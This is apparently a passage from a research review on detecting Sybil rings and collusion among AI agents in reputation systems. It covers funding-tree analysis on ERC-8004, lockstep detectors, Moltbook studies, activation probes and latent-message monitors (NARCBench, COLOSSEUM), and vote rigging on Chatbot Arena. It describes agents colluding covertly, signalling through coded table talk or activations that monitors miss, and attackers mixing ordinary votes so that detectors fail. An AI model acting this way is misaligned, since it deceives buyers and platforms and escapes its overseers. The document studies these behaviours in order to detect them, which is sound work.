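The main field evidence on agents' reputations comes from Xiong and colleagues, who studied the ERC-8004 registry on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The registry prevents an agent's registered owner or operator from rating that agent, but an owner can get around this rule by rating it from a new account.

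However, a new account normally needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues found the account that first sent currency to each reviewer, then that account's first funder, and so on. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same funding tree, with A at its root. They also joined groups across blockchains, so if A first funded B on one blockchain and C on another, B and C counted as part of the same suspected campaign.

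They flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way, and recalculated each agent's score without the flagged ratings.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Feedback from flagged reviewers | Rated agents | Agents left with no valid feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

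On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents would have no score without the flagged reviewers' ratings. For agents that kept some feedback, the effect varied by chain. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median affected score by 11 points, as one would expect if those ratings had inflated it. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised it by 9.1 points, so the flagged reviewers had been harsher than the others. On Base, removing them made almost no difference.

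The harsher ratings are hard to explain as owners boosting their own agents. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated services that rate every agent they can find, or to people trying to make the registry look busy. Xiong and colleagues describe much of the activity as automated reputation seeding, in which groups of accounts rate many agents and reuse the same scores and labels.

Their case studies give stronger evidence than the totals. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder gave 90 ratings to just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a different common funder gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, about three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of these ratings were exactly 70.

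The clearest case was on Base, where one operator used a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way. The method behind the totals in the table leaves out funding from smart contracts, so it could miss an operator that funds its accounts this way. In this case, the researchers had to trace the contract's operator separately.

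### Could an exchange make strangers look like one owner?

Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that sells it and sends it to customers' accounts. Exchanges often pay out from a few large accounts. If two strangers receive their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange account, the blockchain shows the same first funder for both.

Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts because they may be shared infrastructure, but they include ordinary accounts, which exchanges commonly use to pay out funds. They describe no filter for exchange accounts in section 7.6 or Appendix G. The method as described could therefore flag the accounts of honest exchange customers as Sybils.

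Tracing the funding back several steps could make this worse. If an exchange funds Ann and Bob, who have never met, and each then sends currency to a friend, all four accounts belong to one funding tree. A platform that gives new users currency to cover their first fees would create the same pattern.

The size of this error is unknown, because the study has no independent list of which reviewers share an owner. The error could be largest in the Ethereum figures. Flagged reviewers there averaged fewer than three ratings each, while the others averaged about eleven. Throwaway accounts would produce few ratings each, but so would ordinary people who bought currency on an exchange and tried the registry once or twice. The BNB Smart Chain total is more reliable, since one heavily automated group accounts for most of the feedback.

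Other data suggest that much of the feedback is unreliable regardless of who owns the accounts. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. Most of the others had probably not bought anything from the agents they rated, although some agents may have offered free services or accepted other payments. The method flagged 92.6% of the ratings on Base that came with a self-declared proof of payment, the same share as among ratings without any evidence, so such proof did not help identify reliable ratings.

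A follow-up study could remove known exchange accounts and measure how far the totals fall. It could also test whether pairs of reviewers with the same funder rate the same agents more often than their activity would predict, using pairs with different funders for comparison. Customers of an exchange should show little extra overlap, but accounts with one operator would probably show more.

### Common ownership is different from tacit collusion

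Even a perfect funding test would find only Sybil rings, like the 80 accounts on Base. It would miss tacit collusion between independent owners, because their agents would normally have different funders.

A platform could still use funding records to merge all accounts with the same owner before it searches for rings of tacitly colluding agents. Suppose operators X and Y each run ten agents, and each of X's agents gives top marks to all of Y's and vice versa. The rating graph has 200 links between 20 raters and 20 rated agents, which gives an unweighted score of 5.0. After the merger, it has two links, one in each direction between X and Y. Each operator counts once as a rater and once as a rated party, so the score falls to 0.5.

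The dense block came almost entirely from the number of accounts each operator ran. Only a single exchange of favours between two owners might be tacit collusion, and FRAUDAR would never pick out a pair that small. The exchange could also be innocent, and hiding X's ratings from Y would help the platform find out.

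## Timing, repetition and text as behavioural signs

A search for dense groups does not use the time or text of each rating. Timing-based detectors rely on the assumption that unrelated people rarely act on the same targets at the same times. Two strangers might both like a bakery's Facebook page, but they are unlikely to like the same bakery, plumber and online casino, with their likes on each page coming within an hour of each other.

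### Lockstep on Facebook

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) detects fake Likes, which attackers used to make Facebook Pages look popular. It flags a group of at least *n* users who all liked the same *m* or more Pages, if their Likes on each Page fall within one time window. Each Page has its own window, so a group that likes one Page in January and the next in July can still be flagged. CopyCatch also allows for group members who miss some of the Pages.

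Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the paper gives an example in which a group is suspicious if 20 users Like the same five Pages within one week. Under those limits, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages to promote could use every account on the first four Pages. A twentieth account on any other Page would then complete a suspicious group, so each of the remaining 96 Pages could get only 19 Likes in a week. The attacker would get 5,824 Likes that week out of a possible 100,000.

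In February 2013, investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and all 22 had generated Likes deceptively. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. In 13 others, malicious browser extensions had made real people's accounts like the Pages. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) likewise reports that newer spambots look genuine individually and stand out only as a group.

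*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to other actions, such as following accounts and uploading photos. Its system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they share a target or an internet address and occur within a short period, such as an hour. It then divides the number of matches between two accounts by the number of actions they took, counting each matched pair once. If A and B each follow ten accounts and eight of these actions match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap groups accounts that stay similar over a longer period, such as a week.

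In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked a sample and confirmed that over 99% of it was malicious. Facebook's existing tools had missed about 1.9 million of the two million accounts.

Cao and colleagues think attackers synchronise their accounts because they have few machines, often rented by the hour, and because their customers set deadlines. Independent agents that exchange favours have neither constraint. SynchroTrap also discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid false positives, so it would have ignored a ring of ten. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) points out a similar weakness in CopyCatch, whose limits are hard to choose and let smaller attacks through.

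Like the test of correlated residuals, lockstep detection also misses two agents that upvote only each other, whatever its settings.

### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

For *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) collected 30 days of activity by 11,874 AI agents on Moltbook, a site that opened in late January 2026. The data included 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. To look for lockstep, they counted an episode whenever at least five agents acted on one post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes, which on average involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes. Posts with an episode drew 506% more engagement in their first five days than matched posts from the same community and period. Their exposure, measured from snapshots of the site's feeds, was 243% higher.

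This rule is much looser than CopyCatch's, because the agents need only one target in common. Any post that quickly becomes popular can qualify, and nearly one in ten did. The study also lists pairs of agents that commented on many of the same posts, which is closer to the original idea. The two agents in the top pair had written 1,671 and 2,204 comments and had 211 posts in common. If each comment had gone to a different random post, they would have shared about 64. If they had chosen only among posts that attracted comments, roughly 40% of all posts on Moltbook, they would have shared about 159. Most of the overlap can therefore be explained without coordination.

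The 506% figure is partly circular, because the definition of an episode guarantees engagement. Posts in the dataset have 1.8 comments on average. A post on which nine agents each comment once has 400% more than that, even if nobody else responds. A fairer test would count only engagement from other agents after the episode ended.

Exposure has the same problem, since engagement helps a post rise in the feed. The exposure data are also sparse. The 31 snapshots were about 10.5 hours apart, so they span only around 13 of the 30 days, and they contain 3,100 appearances of posts. The paper reports that 87% of the 5,479 coordinated posts appeared in at least one snapshot. That would require almost 4,800 appearances, so the percentage must be wrong or refer to a smaller set of posts.

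The study's labels are also weak, because its comparisons used Moltbook's own spam flags to help decide which posts were coordinated, and nobody checked the results by hand. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* found that the platform deleted 57,093 posts in February, 86.8% of which matched spam keywords, mostly for creating cryptocurrency tokens. A spam flag probably reflects what a post promotes more than whether the agents responding to it were working together.

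Some of the activity came from the platform itself. The X account of Moltbook's creator was linked to 2,328 agents, about a fifth of those in the dataset. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to maintenance and testing. When they excluded activity linked to the system, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, the increase in engagement fell to 365%, and the increase in exposure fell to 105%.

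The researchers also varied the definition of an episode, with puzzling results.

| Minimum number of agents | Episodes within 5 minutes | Episodes within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,485 | 5,010 |
| 5 | 3,040 | 5,479 |
| 7 | 3,211 | 2,058 |

In four of the seven comparisons between neighbouring cells, the looser definition finds fewer episodes. It should still find at least as many posts with an episode, because five agents who act within five minutes also act within ten. Merging might explain the lower episode count, since the method joins overlapping windows on the same post. Two bursts eight minutes apart could count as two episodes with a short window and one with a longer window.

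However, the study gives 5,479 as both the number of episodes and the number of coordinated posts under the main definition, which implies one episode per post. When the minimum drops to three agents, each of those posts must still have at least one episode, even if some episodes merge, but the table shows only 5,010 episodes. The study also reports 13 episodes on comments with an average of 4.15 agents, although the minimum was five. Until someone recalculates these figures, they are good evidence only that Moltbook has many short bursts of activity.

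### Agents that wake on the same timer

Shared software and instructions can lead Moltbook's agents to act together without colluding. Many run on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a timer called a heartbeat. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent joining Moltbook uses this timer to regularly fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. Agents did this every four hours until 5 February 2026 and every 30 minutes afterwards. The checklist was the same for every agent and included instructions to check the feed and consider commenting or posting.

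Suppose 15,000 agents use 30-minute timers and read the same feed. About 5,000 of them wake in any ten minutes. If one in a thousand of those agents comments on the top post, five agents have acted on it and an episode has occurred, even though none of them took the others' actions into account.

Quick responses are normal on Moltbook too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 81% of posts that received comments got the first one within five minutes. Owners' habits also cause coincidences in timing. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe.

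Research experiments can produce the same pattern. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave all their agents the same checklist and woke them every 20 minutes for a week, for about 400 sessions per agent. A detector that looks for lockstep activity could easily mistake such agents for a collusion ring.

A platform could account for timers by comparing only agents on similar schedules, if it knew which those were. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to infer an agent's schedule from the gaps between its posts. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. A result below 0.5 suggests a timer, and the paper takes a result above 1 as a sign that a human was prompting the agent.

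Regular posting around the clock is strong evidence that an account runs on a timer, but irregular posting does little to show that a human is behind it. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that a scheduled agent may reply to a mention between wake-ups, decide not to post, or stop because its owner closed a laptop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, including one that took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a human to have prompted each one. Moltbook would not have to infer a schedule from posting times, because its server could record when each agent fetched the checklist.

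### Puppet accounts and repeated payloads

Zhang and colleagues combined timing with other signs to look for puppet accounts, also called Sybil accounts. In nine days of data on 27,269 agents, they looked for identical text under different names, accounts posting in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only by a number, and agents that reply to themselves. They found at least one of these signs in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%.

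The paper concludes that nearly one in seven agents belongs to a coordinated campaign, but the signs don't support so strong a conclusion. The 1,183 agents that replied to themselves did not need a partner to do so, and only 20 agents had three or more of the signs. The strongest evidence of common ownership is 141 accounts whose names all began with "coalition_node_" and differed only in the number.

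Shared timing is less convincing, because agents on the same timer can match by chance. The closest pair were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute windows in which either posted. However, two agents that post every time they wake on a four-hour timer have a one in 24 chance of always posting in the same windows. On a 30-minute timer, the chance is one in three.

The largest operation in the study posted one line of code 2,411 times under 136 names. The line was a command to create a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Such commands have a fixed format, so independent agents that wanted the token might have posted the same one. The posts had an average score of only 1.3, so whoever ran the operation probably wanted tokens rather than votes.

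Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, that Moltbook has no bot farms. They matched agents to 106,916 X accounts and found that all but eight of the accounts had only one agent. However, this cannot show that the agents had different operators, because one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the matched accounts had no biography and still used the default picture, and the median account had no followers.

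### Votes on Moltbook

Most of this evidence concerns posts and comments, although a ring needs votes to raise its scores. *MoltGraph* has a category for upvotes, but the total number of actions it records, 158,924, almost exactly matches its total for posts and comments. Its episodes must therefore be almost entirely bursts of comments. Without records of who upvoted whom, researchers cannot tell whether any pair of agents traded upvotes.

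Vote totals indicate little about quality, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Across 1.3 million posts, upvotes correlated at only 0.063 with word count and 0.018 with the presence of a link. The strongest correlation, 0.317, was with comment count, perhaps because posts with early votes get seen more. But length is a crude measure of quality, and the OpenClaw study found that average upvotes rose from 1.4 in the shortest quarter of posts to 3.5 in the longest. Both results can be true, because a few posts with thousands of votes can hide a modest trend in the correlation.

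A simpler possible explanation for weak votes is that the checklist did not include upvoting until about 1 March. Of all comments, 97.3% received no upvotes. Even after the change, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the few days observed.

Some upvote totals may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a post with 730,718 upvotes, while Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover the same days plus another month, found a maximum of 7,858. One Moltbook post included working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 vote requests at once. Such attacks might have inflated the earlier totals.

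Votes like these are a poor guide to which posts deserve praise, so the platform cannot easily correct for quality when looking for collusion. But because the median post has no upvotes, five from friendly agents would lift it above most others, and the same five agents repeatedly voting together should be easy to notice.

### What the wording reveals

The text of fake reviews by people has often contained clues. When Mukherjee, Liu and Glance ranked groups of Amazon reviewers, they considered how similar the members' wording was and how far their ratings differed from other reviewers' ratings. Human fraudsters copy text because writing takes time, and they give extreme scores because a moderate score barely changes an average. Accounts that sold Likes on Facebook also tended to share other people's content, write less and use a smaller vocabulary.

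Tone and detail could also help. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid people to write 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels. A trained classifier distinguished these from 400 genuine reviews about 90% of the time, while human judges did little better than chance. The fake reviews had more positive emotion and fewer concrete details about the rooms. Professional fraudsters may write differently from people hired for a study, so the method could do worse on a real site.

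Language models have made fake reviews much harder to detect from their text. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked people to tell genuine product reviews from ones written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and language models did no better. An operator can also generate a hundred differently worded reviews at almost no extra cost.

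Even a perfect test for machine-written text would not help identify colluding agents when every honest reviewer is also a machine. Similar phrasing is also weaker evidence of collusion, because independent agents that run on the same model may share a style.

Exact copies still expose careless operators, but copying is very common on Moltbook, where Zhang and colleagues classed 51.2% of comments as exact duplicates and one text appeared 10,637 times. A platform that flagged every repeated comment would mostly find agents that use templates. Repetition is a more useful sign of collusion when the same accounts repeatedly copy one another on the same targets.

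Praise is also too common to be suspicious. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, classed only 318 of 5,839 comments as negative. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. An agent that likes everything is typical of the site, so a detector should look for one that is generous to a few others and noticeably stricter with everyone else.

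A comment unrelated to its target suggests that the agent never read the target, but this too is ordinary behaviour on Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection in about 65% of the message pairs they examined. A mismatch would be stronger evidence in a marketplace, where a platform could check a review against the job. For example, even a well-written review is false if it praises the speed of a translation the seller never delivered.

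### Which signs still work for agents

Accounts repeatedly choosing the same unlikely targets, the sign CopyCatch started with, remains the most useful sign when the accounts are agents. The platform must first work out how often timers and a shared feed would produce the same choices. If two agents always wake together, see the same 25 posts and upvote two each, they would agree by chance on an average of 0.16 posts per session (2 × 2/25). Over 100 sessions, that is 16 posts, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. If they agreed on 60, the timer and the feed could not explain it, although shared taste still might. The platform could estimate how much agreement taste produces by looking at other pairs of agents that run the same models.

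The platform could also remove the innocent cause, a shared feed, by showing each agent a different random selection of posts. Agents that merely react to the top of the feed would then coincide less often, while agents that look for their partners' posts would still find them unless the platform hid those posts altogether. Moltbook's agents respond quickly to changes in the site's rules. When Moltbook limited new agents' activity on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. To be sure of the cause, the platform should change the feed for only some agents and compare them with the rest.

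When two agents upvote only each other, the order of their votes matters more than whether they vote at the same time. If A becomes more likely to upvote B soon after B has upvoted A, and does not respond this way to other agents' votes, A may be returning favours. Agents running on timers could produce the same sequence by accident, so the platform would need to compare the pair with other pairs on the same schedule. It would also need individual voting records, which the Moltbook studies lacked.

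Speed, fluent writing and a positive tone are much weaker signs of collusion among AI agents than among people. Twenty honest agents could produce a burst of quick, well-written praise just by starting up and following their instructions, while the same burst from twenty human strangers on a shopping site would look odd.

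## Evidence from agents' messages and internal activity

Honest and colluding agents can cast very similar votes at very similar times. Agents also leave records that human reviewers do not, including messages, reasoning traces and activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). These records may show how a favourable vote came about. Activations exist even if the model writes nothing about its plans.

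A rating platform can read public posts and any private messages that pass through its own system, but reasoning traces usually stay with the operator or the model's developer. Activations are even harder to obtain. Developers and anyone running an openly available model can access them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) also lists companies that run every agent in their own product and evaluators with special access before release. A marketplace whose sellers bring their own agents is none of these, so it usually cannot examine those agents' activations.

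Reasoning traces are also weak evidence on their own. In pricing experiments with nine models, *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that the models that colluded most were not the ones whose stated reasoning matched their behaviour least.

### Measuring harm as regret

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents write with what they do. The agents work as a team to divide up software tasks, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings, and they discuss their plans before choosing. Because the researchers wrote the scoring formula, they can calculate the best score the team could have achieved. Regret is the gap between that score and the actual one.

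Suppose four agents divide up some tasks, and the best division would earn the team 40 points. A and B privately agree to keep the easy tasks, and they tell C that a task well suited to it is already taken. The team earns 34 points, so its regret is 6 points.

An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If A and B could not have earned more, but C could have earned 3 more points and D 1 more, then average regret is 0 inside the pair A and B and 2 outside it. Nakamura and colleagues call this difference, here 2, the coalition advantage.

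Team regret alone can miss collusion that shifts rewards without reducing the total. In the hospital simulation, some coalitions included the agent that controlled supplies and had instructions to stay covert. Team regret was about the same as with honest agents, but the coalition usually gained an advantage.

Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the messages from 0 to 5 for evidence of collusion and averaged the scores over three differently worded prompts. They also asked three people to rate 36 of the transcripts. The model's agreement with the human consensus did not differ significantly from an individual person's, but the sample was small enough that the test could have missed a sizeable difference. On one of the prompts, the rank correlation with the consensus was 0.42 for the model and 0.66 for a person.

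The two measures sometimes differ. Nakamura and colleagues call a case direct collusion when both are high, and hidden collusion when a coalition gains an advantage but its messages look innocent. In attempted collusion, agents plan together but fail to act on the plan. Agents running on Kimi-K2, for example, gained little even when they chose first and better tasks were still available.

Hidden collusion is the closest of these to tacit favouring, so it matters how often agents collude this way without being told to. The researchers gave two agents on each team a private channel and compared the results with teams that had only a public one. They did this with 19 models, then repeated it with an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward.

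| Condition | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Chance could easily explain the rises in the 11 models in the first row, so they are weak evidence of hidden collusion. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show a rise, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. The average rise in advantage was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant rise over 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it because its effect was large in the first ten.

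The judge's scores rose more reliably, by 0.51 points on average, but it is unclear what this means. One agent with no instruction to collude sent a message claiming a task that suited it and suggesting that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication. That is ordinary teamwork, and one of the judge's prompts gives 2 points for coordination "that could be normal cooperation". Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

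Reading agents' messages works better when the messages contain a plan. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, a second model read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. This cut the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The audit requires access to the private channel, and the advantage can only be measured if the coalition's members are known.

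### How a probe works

An agent that writes nothing suspicious may still differ internally from an honest one. Researchers can look for this difference with a probe, a simple classifier like those Gorbett and colleagues trained on models' activations. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (5,120 in Qwen3-32B). Researchers collect these lists from honest and colluding agents and find the weights that best separate the two groups. A new agent's score is the weighted sum of its numbers. For example, if each list had only two numbers and the weights were 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with the list (2, 1) would score 2.2 and an agent with (0, 1) would score 0.6.

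Rose and colleagues trained their probes on simulated committees in which four agents vote between two options. In the collusive runs, two members are told to push the worse option, and they talk privately first. In one scenario, they try to secure a liver transplant for a patient favoured by the hospital's largest donor, against the clinical evidence. The researchers kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluding members voted as planned and their messages showed coordination.

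It isn't known which members are colluding, so the detector has to combine the whole group's scores. One method takes the highest score. Another averages the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the rest.

| Four agents' scores | Highest score | Top two minus the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

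The highest score is the same in every row, but subtracting the other scores from it distinguishes a suspicious pair from a single odd agent and from a topic that raises everyone's score. However, this method assumes that exactly two agents collude.

Rose and colleagues also tried a classifier that uses the spread of the scores, another that uses all the agents' activations in order of suspicion, and a measure of how similar the agents' activations are. The best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly their scores shift, and the researchers know of no method that is best in every case.

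### Tests in unfamiliar settings

The NARCBench benchmark tests whether probes trained on committees work in other settings without retraining. Six of its settings involve workplace tasks, such as approving sabotaged code or promoting a stock. On these six, the best method's average AUROC ranged from 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-70B.

At a strict cut-off, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method on the Llama model caught only 38% of the collusive runs. If one group in a hundred colluded, about 28% of the groups it flagged would be colluding. Detection was also worse in a larger group. The best AUROC for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four agents to 0.64 with two among eight.

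The benchmark also includes a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk. The pair invents a new code for each game. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant that the remaining cards were unfavourable. The best probe method had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on each model, but it was not the same method for every model. On GPT-OSS-20B, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40, and someone without labelled examples would not know which to choose.

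Rose and colleagues compared the probes with models that read only the table talk.

| Model reading the table talk | Help it received | Collusive games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the scheme | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the scheme | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
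| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of committee collusion | 11 | 0 |

The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) highlights the test in which Claude flagged every game. But Claude made no mistakes after seeing examples of card counting, even though the codes were different. A transcript can therefore contain enough evidence for a monitor that has been shown what to look for. The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because the probes had also learned only from committees.

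The partner's bets also correlated with the card count, at 0.42 on average, while the other players' correlations were close to zero. Eight hands are too few to judge a single game, but a casino could detect this pattern over many games without reading any messages or activations.

### Detecting collusion or detecting the instruction

In NARCBench, every colluder is instructed to collude and no honest agent is. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the scenarios and giving all four agents the same final prompt. They also checked that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents, but since neither half had the instruction, this check cannot rule out that probes detect the instruction rather than collusion.

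*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests the problem by adding agents that receive the instruction to collude but refuse. A probe trained to separate colluders from refusers succeeded mostly by detecting a note about the refusal. Its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the context. The paper also uses a sounder design, in which all agents get the same prompt and each chooses whether to join.

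The test closest to a rating task involved agents with no instruction to collude. Rose and colleagues used a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limited message length, so neither agent could send enough for the other to check the work properly. Some agents accepted the work anyway, and Rose and colleagues counted at least one colluding agent in 229 of 480 rounds. A model that read the agents' justifications and reflections found mentions of coordination in only two of those 229 rounds.

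The committee-trained probes did poorly on these agents. The best method had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues ran another test without instructions, based on the message board that OpenAI's agents built during the Hugging Face intrusion. Only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to use, too few to measure a detector's performance.

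Some of the 229 rounds may not be collusion. An agent might accept work it cannot check out of carelessness or politeness, with no coordination to mention. Rose and colleagues say this needs further analysis. They did not test whether either agent would have stopped accepting if the other had, and that dependence is what would make the arrangement tacit collusion. A platform might be able to spot these cases without a probe, because its own records could show that an agent approved work it never fully received.

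### Messages that contain no text

Agents can also communicate without writing anything. In latent communication, one agent passes some of its activations directly into another's input, so the transcript doesn't show what they exchanged. Developers have good reason to use it, since the LatentMAS system reportedly ran three to seven times faster than agents that exchange text. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that most work on such systems aims at cooperation and efficiency.

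Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, propose a monitor for these exchanges with three layers:

1. Measure how unusual the passed activations are compared with those in ordinary exchanges on the same task.
2. Compare the receiver's decision with its decision in a matching run where the message was blocked or harmless.
3. Break the activations down into a small set of features and look for ones that are rare or absent in ordinary exchanges.

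A suspicious exchange moves to the second layer only if it scores higher than 95% of ordinary exchanges. The second layer compares what an agent would do with the message blocked and with it delivered, so that the monitor doesn't treat every unusual message as harmful. For example, if a bidder would offer 60 credits on average with the message blocked and 45 with it delivered, the message lowered its average bid by 15 credits.

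Kaur and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated auctions where cartel members tried to keep bids low. The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model, although no single layer averaged more than 0.82. When the agents ran on different models, the researchers had to translate activations from one model's format to the other's, and the average AUROC was 0.854.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers designed the secret signal and told the receiver to expect a private message and infer its intent, so the agents did not invent the channel. The AUROCs also combine latent collusion with collusion in text, so they do not show how well the monitor detects latent messages alone. The second layer needs a matching harmless run for each suspicious exchange, which a platform can produce only if it can rerun the agents. The testbed includes voting and reputation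 scenarios, but the study used only the auction.

### What carries over to ratings

Regret would be useful on a rating platform that had an independent measure of quality. For a sample of coding jobs, the platform could test whether the delivered code ran and calculate how much buyers lost by trusting the sellers' scores. This would measure the harm but not identify its cause, since honest mistakes also mislead buyers.

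The method of comparing decisions with and without a message could also help when agents favour each other without communicating. Instead of removing a message, the platform could run the earlier experiment of hiding B's upvotes from agent A, using a copy of A so that the live agent never sees a false record. The platform would not need access to A's activations, but it would need to host the agent or have its operator's cooperation.

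It is less clear that a probe could detect tacit favouring. If agent A upvotes B because it expects an upvote in return, A's activations might represent that expectation, but if A upvotes B out of habit, its activations might look the same as when it upvotes a stranger's good work. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring communication, and they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, but every collusive run in NARCBench begins with a private conversation. None of these studies tests a probe on agents that exchange ratings over many rounds without instructions to collude.

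Researchers could run such a test by giving all agents the same neutral instructions and having them rate each other repeatedly. They could use the copying experiment to find out which agents' favours depended on getting favours back, then train a probe on some of the pairs and test it on others. Even a successful probe could be used only where someone can obtain the models' activations. The organisers of the Agents4Science conference, for example, would have needed the developers of their three reviewer models to run it.

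## How detectors fare when agents adapt

Most of the detectors described so far faced rings that made little effort to evade them. Adaptive agents change their behaviour in response to a detector or its penalties, so a ring of them may stop producing the pattern the detector was designed to find. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote.

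### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which fits all the ratings together so that the gap between two models' ratings reflects how often one beats the other. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who wants to move one model up the ranking, working offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models.

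An attacker can often use trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an anonymous answer. It could then vote only when its target model appears, but with over 190 models on the site, that happens in about 1% of contests. A broader strategy uses every contest, because the rating method fits all ratings together and a vote between two other models can also change the target's position. With 20,000 votes, the narrow strategy raised the target about four places and the broad one about ten. The broad strategy raised it five or six places even when the target never appeared in a contest. A search for accounts that all favor the same target would miss such an attack.

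Min and colleagues then tried three defences. The first suspended any voter who cast the same vote 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain for an attacker that abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker can easily evade it by varying its votes.

The second defence was a likelihood test, which calculates how probable a voter's record would be if the voter behaved like everyone else. It detected one version of the broad strategy until the attacker cast about 20% of its votes as an ordinary voter would. Detection accuracy then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of its gain in ranking. Another version, which relied only on the public ratings, was hard to detect even without these ordinary votes.

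The third defence discarded any vote against a model that the ratings gave more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model really beats another in 75% of contests, the filter removes the other 25% of votes, so the stronger model appears never to lose.

### Raising the price of an attack

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers and judged defences by how much they would cost an attacker. If an attack needs *N* actions and the site allows *m* per account, then

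cost = (*N*/*m*) × price of an account + *N* × price of an action + cost of learning to recognise the models,

with *N*/*m* rounded up. Without defences, the first two terms are negligible and the attack costs about $440.

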